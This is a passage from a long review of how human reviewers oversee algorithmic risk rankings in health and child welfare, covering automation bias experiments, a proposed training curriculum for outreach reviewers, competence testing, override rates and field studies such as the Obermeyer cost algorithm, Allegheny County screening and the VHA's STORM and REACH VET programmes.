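A course can teach people about AI without making them better at catching its errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated its influence higher than the other students did, so they seemed to notice that it had changed their minds but not whether it had improved their answers. Every student attended the lecture, so the study cannot show whether it helped.

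*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan in which faulty advice lowered doctors' scores compared with correct advice. All the doctors had AI training, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to faulty advice, but not how much worse they would have done without training.

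Changing what doctors saw on the screen did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three. Some also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other doctors. The score doesn't measure the share of errors they caught, but the result suggests that a warning about a particular case can add to general training.

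Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of whether training has worked. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. A course evaluated by asking nurses how confident they feel could therefore appear successful even if they catch no more errors than before.

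Another approach is to teach people where a particular tool tends to fail. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that automatically generates descriptions of these weak spots, which are then taught to users. The training made people more accurate at classifying images with a model's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model.

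Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. In their experiment, teaching helped people predict when the language model would be wrong, but did not make their final answers more accurate. Someone who knows not to trust an answer may still be unable to work out the right one. An outreach reviewer may find this easier if she can look up the missing fact, but she can't tell which patients in a group need help just from knowing that the algorithm often ranks the group too low.

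A reviewer can also learn to override more often without learning when to do it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice, so about two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Evaluations of training should therefore measure both the detection rate and the wrongful removal rate.

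### Why feedback has to be deliberate

Doctors may not learn from experience that a ranking is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 doctors decide whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to it. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

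The doctors still gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones, and rated it more effective for the "high" group. One likely reason is that they treated fewer "low" patients and so saw fewer of them recover. Outreach staff get even less feedback, because they hear almost nothing about the patients they never call.

Airports supply the missing feedback with software that inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, in about 3% of bags at one European airport. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was one of these inserted images. This method measures screeners' performance well, as explained below, but does not by itself prove that the feedback improves it.

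Separate practice sessions have improved threat detection among airport baggage screeners. Staff at two European airports practised for about 20 minutes a week on software that adapted to their mistakes and showed whether each answer was right. Within six months they were much better at distinguishing dangerous bags from harmless ones, even when the threats were new to them but similar to the practice items. Colleagues who used conventional training software improved little or not at all. The practice continued throughout, so these results don't show how long the skill would last without it.

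### A curriculum for outreach reviewers

The table below lists what a course might contain. "Experiment" means the evidence comes from experiments on other tasks. "Rule" means a law or official guidance described earlier requires or recommends the item, at least for some tools.

| Topic | What the reviewer should learn or practise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the programme | Who should get the call or the place, and who already has similar help | Judgement |
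| Prediction target | What the score predicts, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong | Rule |
| Weak groups | Which kinds of patient the tool often ranks too high or too low | Rule; experiments show better anticipation of errors, not better decisions |
| Data faults | How to recognise stale, missing or mismatched information | Judgement |
| Past errors | Finding real wrongful inclusions and omissions, with feedback | Experiment |
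| Overrides | When to add, remove or move a patient, and how to do it in the software | Rule on having the power; judgement on when to use it |
| Reasons | Recording the fact behind each decision | Rule on keeping a record; judgement on its wording |
| Patterns | When to report a fault that may affect many patients | Judgement |

Reviewers should learn a tool's purpose together with what it predicts, because errors often arise where the two differ. If a tool predicts hospital admissions, a patient with a planned operation may score high without needing care coordination. Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than knowledge of AI. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked 148 final-year students to judge a chatbot's answers to exam questions. A median of 61% judged each answer correctly, where guessing would give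 50%. In the students' own opinion, pathology and case-based teaching had helped them most.

Weak groups are worth teaching if they account for many errors and help the reviewer tell good rankings from bad. Stringham and colleagues measure the first quality by coverage, which is a pattern's share of all the tool's errors. They measure the second by error ratio, which is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of correct ones among the outputs that fit the pattern.

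Suppose the invented list of 2,000 patients, 100 of them wrongful inclusions, contains 90 patients who also attend another hospital. If 30 of the 90 don't belong on the list, the pattern covers 30% of the errors and has an error ratio of 30/60, or 0.5, the minimum that Stringham and colleagues used. Suppose also that 800 listed patients are over 75 and 44 of them don't belong. That pattern covers 44% of the errors, but its error ratio is 0.06. A nurse warned about patients over 75 would have to check hundreds of correct records, so the warning about other hospitals is more useful.

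Data faults are easier to teach with whole records than with a list of definitions. A reviewer should check the date of the last entry, look for letters from other hospitals, and notice when a low score is based on very little information. The man with worsening heart failure and a nearly empty record is a good practice case because the reviewer should find his old notes rather than accept the score.

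When trainees review past errors, they should see only the information that was available on the day the tool ranked the patient. Including a letter that arrived a month later would make the exercise too easy. Trainees should decide, give a reason and then immediately learn the answer. The set should include errors above and below the cut-off, because the Berlin students improved only at catching the kind of failure they had practised on.

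Reviewers need a rule for deciding whether to override the algorithm in doubtful cases, such as keeping any patient whom they have no specific reason to remove. When they do remove someone, they should record the deciding fact and its source, such as "bowel screening completed in March, letter from another hospital", rather than "not suitable", which a colleague can't check.

Someone other than the reviewer needs to investigate patterns of faults, and the reviewer shouldn't have to prove a pattern before reporting it. A nurse might report any fault she finds in three patients on the same list, though three is only a suggestion, and report a suspected disadvantage to a whole group immediately.

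### Who should review

Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When an AI label was wrong, members of the public erred 75.5% of the time and tutors erred 66.0% of the time. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among radiographers when the AI was wrong. The mammogram experiment described earlier showed the same pattern.

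These studies compare experts with beginners or the public, not nurses with clerks. The most senior clinician is not always the best reviewer, because a reviewer can spot an error only with the relevant information.

A clerk can see that a patient has already confirmed an appointment, has two records or has moved away. She may not have permission to read clinical notes, or may not be able to interpret them. This hardly matters for reminder calls, because most of the useful facts are administrative.

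A care coordinator may know that a patient already has a support worker, or that his daughter stopped looking after him last month. Some of this never reaches the record the tool uses. But she lacks such knowledge of patients she has never met, and might favour those she knows.

A nurse can judge whether symptoms, test results and medicines suggest a need that the score does not reflect. This makes nurses the best placed of the three to review a below-the-line sample for care coordination, where recognising an omission may take clinical judgement. Their time is expensive, so it would be wasteful to use it on disconnected phone numbers.

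It makes sense for a clerk to correct the administrative facts on a care coordination list before a nurse or care coordinator decides who fits the programme. The second reviewer should see more than the clerk's notes, or she will repeat the clerk's mistakes.

### Testing competence

A test before live work needs records whose right answers the service already knows. It should measure how many errors the trainee finds and how many correct entries she changes. The service should also ask her which fact she relied on, since some of the Berlin students looked at the right information without taking it in.

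Suppose the test has 80 records, 20 of them wrongful inclusions, and takes about four hours. If trainees must find 10 errors to pass, someone who finds 70% of errors in the long run would pass about 98% of the time, and someone who finds 20% would pass less than 1% of the time. The test reliably excludes very weak reviewers but cannot rank the others precisely, because a trainee who finds 12 of the 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

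Wrongful removals are harder to measure. Among the 60 patients who belong on the list, a reviewer who wrongly removes 1% would remove 0.6 on average, and one who wrongly removes 3% would remove 1.8. A service could not reliably distinguish these reviewers with one test, yet in the earlier example this difference determined whether review improved the list. To distinguish them, the service would need several hundred correct records. Alternatively, it could pool the results of several reviewers to see whether the training works overall.

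Scoring individuals fairly can require a lot of testing, as airport data show. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. A screener's score reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images, meaning 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. These scores also predicted who would catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through.

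Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person tested. They use a standard formula in which making a test *k* times as long changes its reliability from *r* to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A test with a reliability of 0.7 at 100 images would need about 170 images to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The numbers for outreach could be quite different, but a manager should be wary of disciplining a nurse over her result on 20 planted errors.

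A reasonable starting point is to retest reviewers after three months and then every year, with an extra test whenever the tool's prediction target, data or cut-off changes, though no experiment described here establishes how often to retest. Each test should use new cases so that reviewers can't answer from memory. Errors are more common in a test than on a good list, so a service also needs to seed errors in live work to check whether reviewers still catch them there.

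### Authority and time

Training addresses only some of the causes of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how users, the design of the technology and the organisation contribute to it. A nurse who can recognise errors will correct few of them if the software hides the patient's last screening date, or if her manager has to approve every removal from the outreach list.

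Time affects how well a reviewer can use her training. In an earlier Berlin experiment, the students who noticed that a diagnosis was wrong spent longer on the readings that contradicted it. A daily quota would discourage reviewers from taking that extra time. If a service allows 50 hours instead of 100 for the 2,000 records, the reviewer has 90 seconds for each, which may not be enough to open an outside letter.

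Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this, even for experts. A clerk who checks the list while answering the phone is therefore likely to miss errors she caught when tested. She needs protected time for the review, the power to change the list herself, and the name of someone who can stop the outreach calls if she finds a fault that affects many patients.

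## What reviewers do in working systems

Experiments show how people treat an algorithm's output over an hour or two. Working systems produce months or years of real decisions, but usually nobody knows which of the tool's outputs were wrong. Researchers did find out for two American tools, one that chose patients for extra care and one that helped staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The doctors who used the health tool seem to have corrected very little of its fault, while the child welfare staff corrected a good deal of their tool's.

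### A tool that predicted cost

The closest field evidence on outreach lists comes from a large American academic hospital. It used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs more attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

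The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it gave the primary care doctor information from the patient's health records and claims, and asked the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

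The tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia at any given score.

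The fault was in the prediction target, which was cost. American health care spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, poor access to transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. A tool that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank Black patients too low for a programme meant for the sickest patients.

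To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of patients above it who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### What the doctors changed

The hospital asked its doctors about patients far below the automatic threshold. This gave them a better chance than a nurse who checks only an outreach list to find people the tool had ranked too low.

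Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled (1.3% of the sample) with the patients that four simulated rules would have enrolled. Each rule filled the same number of places.

| Who gets a place | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients at each score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
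| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random rule simulates enrolment if doctors used only the score. The actual Black share of enrolled patients was 0.9 percentage points higher than under this rule, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.83). If doctors had picked the sickest patients at each score, the Black share would have been 8.6 points higher than under the random rule. Doctors therefore made at most about a tenth of the possible correction, and possibly none.

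The last column supports the same conclusion. Enrolled patients had about as many chronic conditions as randomly chosen patients with the same scores, so the results give no sign that doctors were using the records to find sicker patients.

But these figures reflect the whole enrolment process, not only the doctors' judgement. Eligibility also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether she lived in a nursing home and whether her insurance had been continuous. The simulations could not account for all such factors. If the eligibility rules excluded many of the sickest patients, doctors may have chosen well among those who remained. Some patients may also have declined the offer.

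The study also can't show how much reviewing took place. About 45% of patients were above the lower threshold, or roughly 35 for every patient who enrolled. A doctor who considered all 35 and chose one would look the same in these data as a doctor who opened one record and ignored the rest. Records of which patients each doctor reviewed would have distinguished the two.

The study therefore shows that a hospital can give doctors the records, ask for their judgement and still end up with a programme whose racial make-up is close to what the scores alone would produce. It does not show that doctors cannot recognise a patient who needs help.

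### Changes to the tool since 2019

The study describes one tool as it worked between 2013 and 2015. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the model's prediction target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

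PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the tool as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. Government Technology reported that in October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The study had also found that the model predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

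Other work supports the diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues built three models of their own that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions that flared up. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared similar targets using a different statistical measure and found that Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

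Badly chosen targets are common but not universal. A University of Chicago group that has helped health systems examine their algorithms since November 2019 often finds them, according to Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay*. The consultancy Milliman, which had a commercial interest in the result, tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients in 2020 and found no racial bias by Obermeyer and colleagues' definition.

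These follow-ups all concern the scores, so the comparison with doctors' choices still comes from one hospital. Today's version of the tool may not have the same fault.

### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Staff decide whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", although staff can still decline it if a supervisor approves.

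Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had made database queries return zeros for some facts about families, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done.

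Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but their choices changed. They investigated 71% of the cases that should have had a mandatory label, up from 58% before.

Staff were also good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Their choices look sound, because investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

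Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of the cases the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were somewhat more sceptical of the wrong labels but still accepted most of them. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the score was only one of the things staff had to consider.

Staff had information that the faulty tool lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they could not test each factor separately, and they ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

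Staff may have read the history, listened to the caller and reached their own view without noticing the fault. The tool displayed only a score, and the researchers suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if they had been able to see the data behind the score. They add that showing the data could also have discouraged staff from checking the original records. Reviewers can correct many individual errors without anyone realising that the errors have a common cause.

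The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because some of the underlying data changed as cases developed, for example when staff identified a different person as the suspected abuser. A few apparent corrections may therefore reflect facts that staff knew at the time but the database recorded later. The researchers expected these changes to affect scores much less than the technical fault did.

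### Why the child welfare staff did better than the doctors

Both groups could look at records as well as the score, so access to information does not fully explain the difference. The kind of fault probably mattered. The child welfare tool contradicted facts available on another screen. The health tool's prediction of cost was accurate, so a doctor who checked it against the patient's claims would have found nothing wrong.

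The two groups also did different work. Child welfare staff had to decide on every report, whatever its score. The hospital only asked doctors to consider a large number of patients, and nothing in the study suggests that they had to record a decision on each one. An outreach list is more like the hospital's arrangement.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if Allegheny County had investigated every case the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. When staff made the decisions, the figures were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

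The researchers conclude that staff reduced the racial disparity the tool would have produced alone. But before the tool arrived, staff investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Staff may therefore have carried on much as before, with the tool hardly changing the racial balance of their decisions. The tool's larger gap is also hypothetical, because the county never used the tool alone.

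Stapleton and colleagues wrote this analysis because the county told them their original data contained errors, including children with more than one identification number. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it. With corrected data, staff were 2 points more accurate. The researchers no longer think the data can show which is better. A hospital that compares its reviewers with its tool could also get the wrong answer because of duplicate patient records.

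A randomised trial in another American county gives stronger evidence that staff can use a score well. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly assigned 4,681 reported families to teams' usual decision-making process, with or without a similar tool. With the tool, teams did not investigate more families overall or more high-scoring families, but hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in that group. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to related information, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

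This trial measured how much a tool helped people who already made the decisions, but an outreach service usually wants to know how much a person adds to a ranking. Grimon and Mills could not test this directly, because leaving decisions to the algorithm was neither legal nor practical, but they estimate that people with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The teams also had about five members who discussed each family together, which few services could afford for a list of reminder calls.

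### Pharmacists and two risk scores

People who choose patients without a tool may not be a reliable standard for judging one. Korup, Almarsdóttir and Magnussen (2023), in *Comparison of prioritisation algorithms for the selection of patients for medication reviews*, studied a Danish emergency department where one pharmacist was on duty each day to check patients' medicines. The check is clinical, but deciding who gets one is much like prioritising patients for outreach.

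Korup observed six pharmacists for three days each. The researchers then calculated two risk scores for all 1,133 patients admitted during the study. One, MERIS, uses kidney function, the number of drugs and how risky those drugs are. The other, a modified version of a New Zealand tool called ART, adds up points for items such as age, chronic disease and test results. The pharmacists did not use either score.

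The scores often differed from the pharmacists' choices. MERIS gave a high-risk rating to only 37.8% of the patients pharmacists selected and to about 26% of those they considered but did not select, so patients with a high MERIS score were only a little more likely to be selected. Modified ART rated 33.0% of the selected patients as medium- or high-risk.

The department told the pharmacists to prioritise patients who had stayed longest and those whose medicines were not yet in the electronic record, rather than the patients at highest risk. Korup and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain much of the disagreement, so these figures do not necessarily mean that the scores were poor.

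The pharmacists rated 46% of all their reviews "not important". They rated 25% of their reviews of MERIS high-risk patients "very important", compared with 10% for low-risk patients, so the score seems to have contained useful information that the department's rules did not use. But it was far from sufficient, because 15 of the 36 "very important" reviews were for low-risk patients.

The pharmacists actively selected or rejected only 450 of the 1,133 patients. They had no time to consider the other 683, or at least made no decision about them. A service that counts every unselected patient as a considered rejection will greatly overestimate how much review took place.

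### What organisations believe about their checks

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), part of a report on automated hiring, describes a similar mistake by employers. Most of the employers the regulator spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO found that managers prioritised high-scoring candidates and approved the rejection of low scorers without real thought or, in some cases, did nothing about them.

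In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score and can read every candidate's answers, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though she clicks the button to make them.

The ICO's findings show how the problem arises but not how common it is, because the ICO does not give the number of employers who worked this way. The manager has the access, authority and training, but she has too many candidates and can use a label to decide where to save time. A nurse with a ranked list of patients is in the same position.

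Survey results are more reassuring. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 84% of businesses that used AI reported checking or adding to its output, with 67% reporting "significant" input or checking and 17% reporting "some". Another 10% reported "a little", and 2% reported none.

The 84% is weak evidence about outreach. The survey, conducted between February and May 2025, excluded the health sector. Of the 700 businesses using AI, 85% used it to process or generate language, and only 21% used the kind of machine learning that typically produces a ranking. Proofreading a blog post before publishing it is much easier than identifying a patient who is missing from a list.

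The survey also recorded what the person responsible for technology believed, not what staff did, and the employers in the ICO's study would presumably have given reassuring answers too. In follow-up interviews, most businesses said someone always reviewed the output, but only a few had a specific procedure for doing so.

Public records of health outreach tools are scarce. The UK government's register of algorithmic tools that significantly influence public decisions had more than 100 entries by November 2025. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites examples from the register, including fraud detection, tax investigations and child maintenance, but none involves health outreach. The duty to publish applies to central government departments and arm's-length bodies, so many tools in local hospitals and general practices may never appear in the register.

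California's transparency document on its Medi-Cal ranking is much more detailed, but its figures measure the models, not the staff who will act on the results. Health plans do not have to use the ranking's tiers yet, so there is little routine practice to audit. The Manchester pilot still provides the best observations of staff at work.

### What an override rate can show

Many services could easily count how often reviewers change the tool's ranking. This override rate is tempting as a measure of oversight, but it combines good and bad decisions. For removals from an outreach list, it equals

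*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e*, *d* and *f* are again the error rate, the detection rate and the wrongful removal rate. Very different reviewers can produce the same total. In the invented list of 2,000 patients with 100 wrongful inclusions, suppose that three reviewers each remove 97 people:

| Reviewer | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
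| Very accurate | 90 | 7 | 4.85% | 17 |
| The nurse in the earlier example | 40 | 57 | 4.85% | 117 |
| Picks names at random | 5 | 92 | 4.85% | 187 |

The list started with 100 errors, so one reviewer improves it greatly and the other two make it worse. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the three reviewers apart.

A fall in the override rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the list has improved, that reviewers are paying less attention, or that the software has made overriding harder. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, which presumably led staff to accept some labels they doubted.

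A target for overrides would make matters worse. If managers expect reviewers to change at least 5% of entries, a reviewer with a good list will have to remove people who belong on it. A reviewer whose managers treat overrides as a sign of poor discipline will leave errors alone.

A system that counts only formal removals would miss some overrides. In the Manchester pilot, clerks never called many of the high-risk patients on their lists, which had the same effect on those patients as formally removing them.

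Staff in Allegheny County rejected 34% of mandatory labels. That rate alone could reflect either good independent judgment or disregard for a useful tool. When researchers recalculated the scores, they found that staff had rejected 43% of the wrong labels, and therefore slightly under 34% of the right ones, which suggests that staff could distinguish between them, but not very well.

Most services have no corrected scores to compare a reviewer's decisions with, but they can ask a second person to judge a random sample of entries, including ones the reviewer left unchanged, without knowing what the reviewer decided. Later outcomes are a weaker guide because they are not recorded equally for everyone. Allegheny County learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated, and an outreach service similarly learns least about the patients nobody calls.

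## Trials and evaluations of outreach programmes with a review step

Observing reviewers shows how they change a ranking, but rarely whether patients benefit. The largest studies of that question come from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans. In two of its programmes, staff must review the patients whom an algorithm ranks as high-risk and record what they did.

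Both reviews are clinical. Staff look at medicines, mental health and treatment plans, and a mistake can be fatal. The studies also evaluate the prediction, the review and the follow-up care or contact together, so they can't show how much the review adds.

### STORM: patients who take opioids

The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) ranks VHA patients prescribed opioid painkillers. It estimates each patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes the dashboard that clinicians see. The dashboard shows the risk as a percentage and as a label from low to very high, along with the patient's risk factors, the precautions staff have already taken and any upcoming appointments.

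In March 2018 VHA told every medical centre to set up teams from several disciplines to review all patients labelled "very high" risk. The label then meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1% nationally. Each team considered the patient's risk, prescriptions and existing precautions, and could check the state's database of controlled drugs. It decided whether the patient needed anything more, such as a pain specialist or a kit of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Staff recorded the review and any action in a standard note in the medical record.

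VHA tested the programme by changing the cut-off. All 140 medical centres started with the top 1% in April 2018. In February 2019 a randomly chosen group of centres extended the "very high" label to the top 5% (a predicted risk above 6.09%), and the rest followed in August 2019. This is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every centre eventually switches. Researchers can compare each centre with its own earlier results and with centres that have not switched, and adjust for changes over time. The centres did not know which group they were in.

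The trial followed 44,042 patients whose predicted risk fell between the top 1% and the top 5%. It left out the top 1% because staff had to review those patients throughout. The results therefore apply to expanding the programme to people at somewhat lower risk, and can't show how well the reviews worked for the original group.

| Outcome within 127 days | Under the 1% cut-off | Under the 5% cut-off | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
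|---|---|---|---|
| Documented case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.1 (3.64 to 7.23) |
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | No significant difference |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely under the wider cut-off. The nine kinds of adverse events included overdoses, accidents, falls and suicide-related events. Patients under the wider cut-off also received about 0.5 more precautions on average (0.385 to 0.610).

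### Why deaths fell but recorded events did not

The trial's researchers suggest that the difference comes from how VHA learns about each outcome. An overdose or a fall enters its records only if the patient comes to VHA for care, whereas VHA learns of deaths either way. A review may bring patients into closer contact with VHA, so staff record events they would otherwise have missed, and this could hide a real reduction. The mix of events may also matter, because falls were the most common, at 7.3%, and a review of opioid prescriptions may not prevent many of them.

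The effect on deaths is uncertain. The researchers added mortality as an exploratory outcome after the trial began. The raw death rates were almost equal, so the finding depends on the adjustment for time, medical centre and patients' characteristics, although a stepped-wedge trial needs that adjustment. The raw comparison is also slightly unfair, because the researchers stopped counting control patients' outcomes when their centre switched to the intervention, which shortened the period in which some control patients' deaths could be counted.

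The size of the effect is hard to explain by reviews alone. At a death rate of 6.7%, the odds ratio implies about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The wider cut-off produced about 26 extra reviews per 100 patients, and at the same death rate about 1.7 of those patients would have died without a review. To explain the whole effect, the reviews would have had to prevent about 80% of those deaths, which is difficult to believe even if staff reviewed the sickest patients first. At the weak end of the confidence interval, the figure is about 22%, which is more plausible.

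Some of the benefit may have come from the "very high" label. A doctor who saw it on the dashboard might have prescribed differently even if no team reviewed the case, and the researchers list changes in prescribing as a possible explanation. Patients under both cut-offs had a score on the dashboard, so the trial tested the combined effect of the label and the required review. It did not test the effect of having a prediction or the effect of review alone.

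Expanding the programme also strained clinicians' time in many centres. Some centres that switched late may have begun the extra reviews early, which would make the measured effects smaller than the true effects.

*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that STORM predicts less accurately for veterans who are older, non-white or female. It also notes that VHA had updated the model only once, with data from 2014 and 2015.

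### REACH VET: patients at risk of suicide

VHA's other programme, REACH VET, works more like an outreach list. Since 2017, it has used a model with 61 variables to list, every month, the 0.1% of patients at each medical centre with the highest predicted risk of suicide. In June 2021, the lists at seven centres had between 16 and 46 names each, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Veteran Suicide* (2022).

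A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the record, decides whether the veteran's care is adequate, and contacts the veteran to offer more care. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that these conversations have no script, and that coordinators and clinicians must document them in the health record.

VHA introduced REACH VET everywhere without a randomised trial, so researchers had to find a comparison group. Comparing patients before and after they join the list would be misleading, because many join soon after a crisis and would have improved anyway. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) corrected for this by subtracting twice, using data on 173,313 people.

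For example, the share of listed patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before listing to the six months after. Among patients just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points, a difference of 6 points. The researchers then applied the same model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. The share fell by 7 points among patients the model would have listed and by 3 points among those just below the cut-off, a difference of 4 points. Subtracting this from the 6 points gives an estimated programme effect of 2 points.

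Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6), a large change for such a simple adjustment. Trends in recorded attempts also differed slightly between the groups before listing, which weakens the comparison. For both reasons, the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

McCarthy and colleagues found smaller changes in engagement. Listed patients completed an average of 0.31 more outpatient appointments (0.06 to 0.55) and missed a slightly smaller share of their booked appointments. They had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients. Those without a recent suicide safety plan were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one.

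The programme had no measurable effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years. Before the programme, listed patients died by suicide at 1.34 times the rate of patients just below the cut-off over 12 months, and once it was running the ratio was 1.68. The second ratio divided by the first is a hazard ratio of 1.25 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67).

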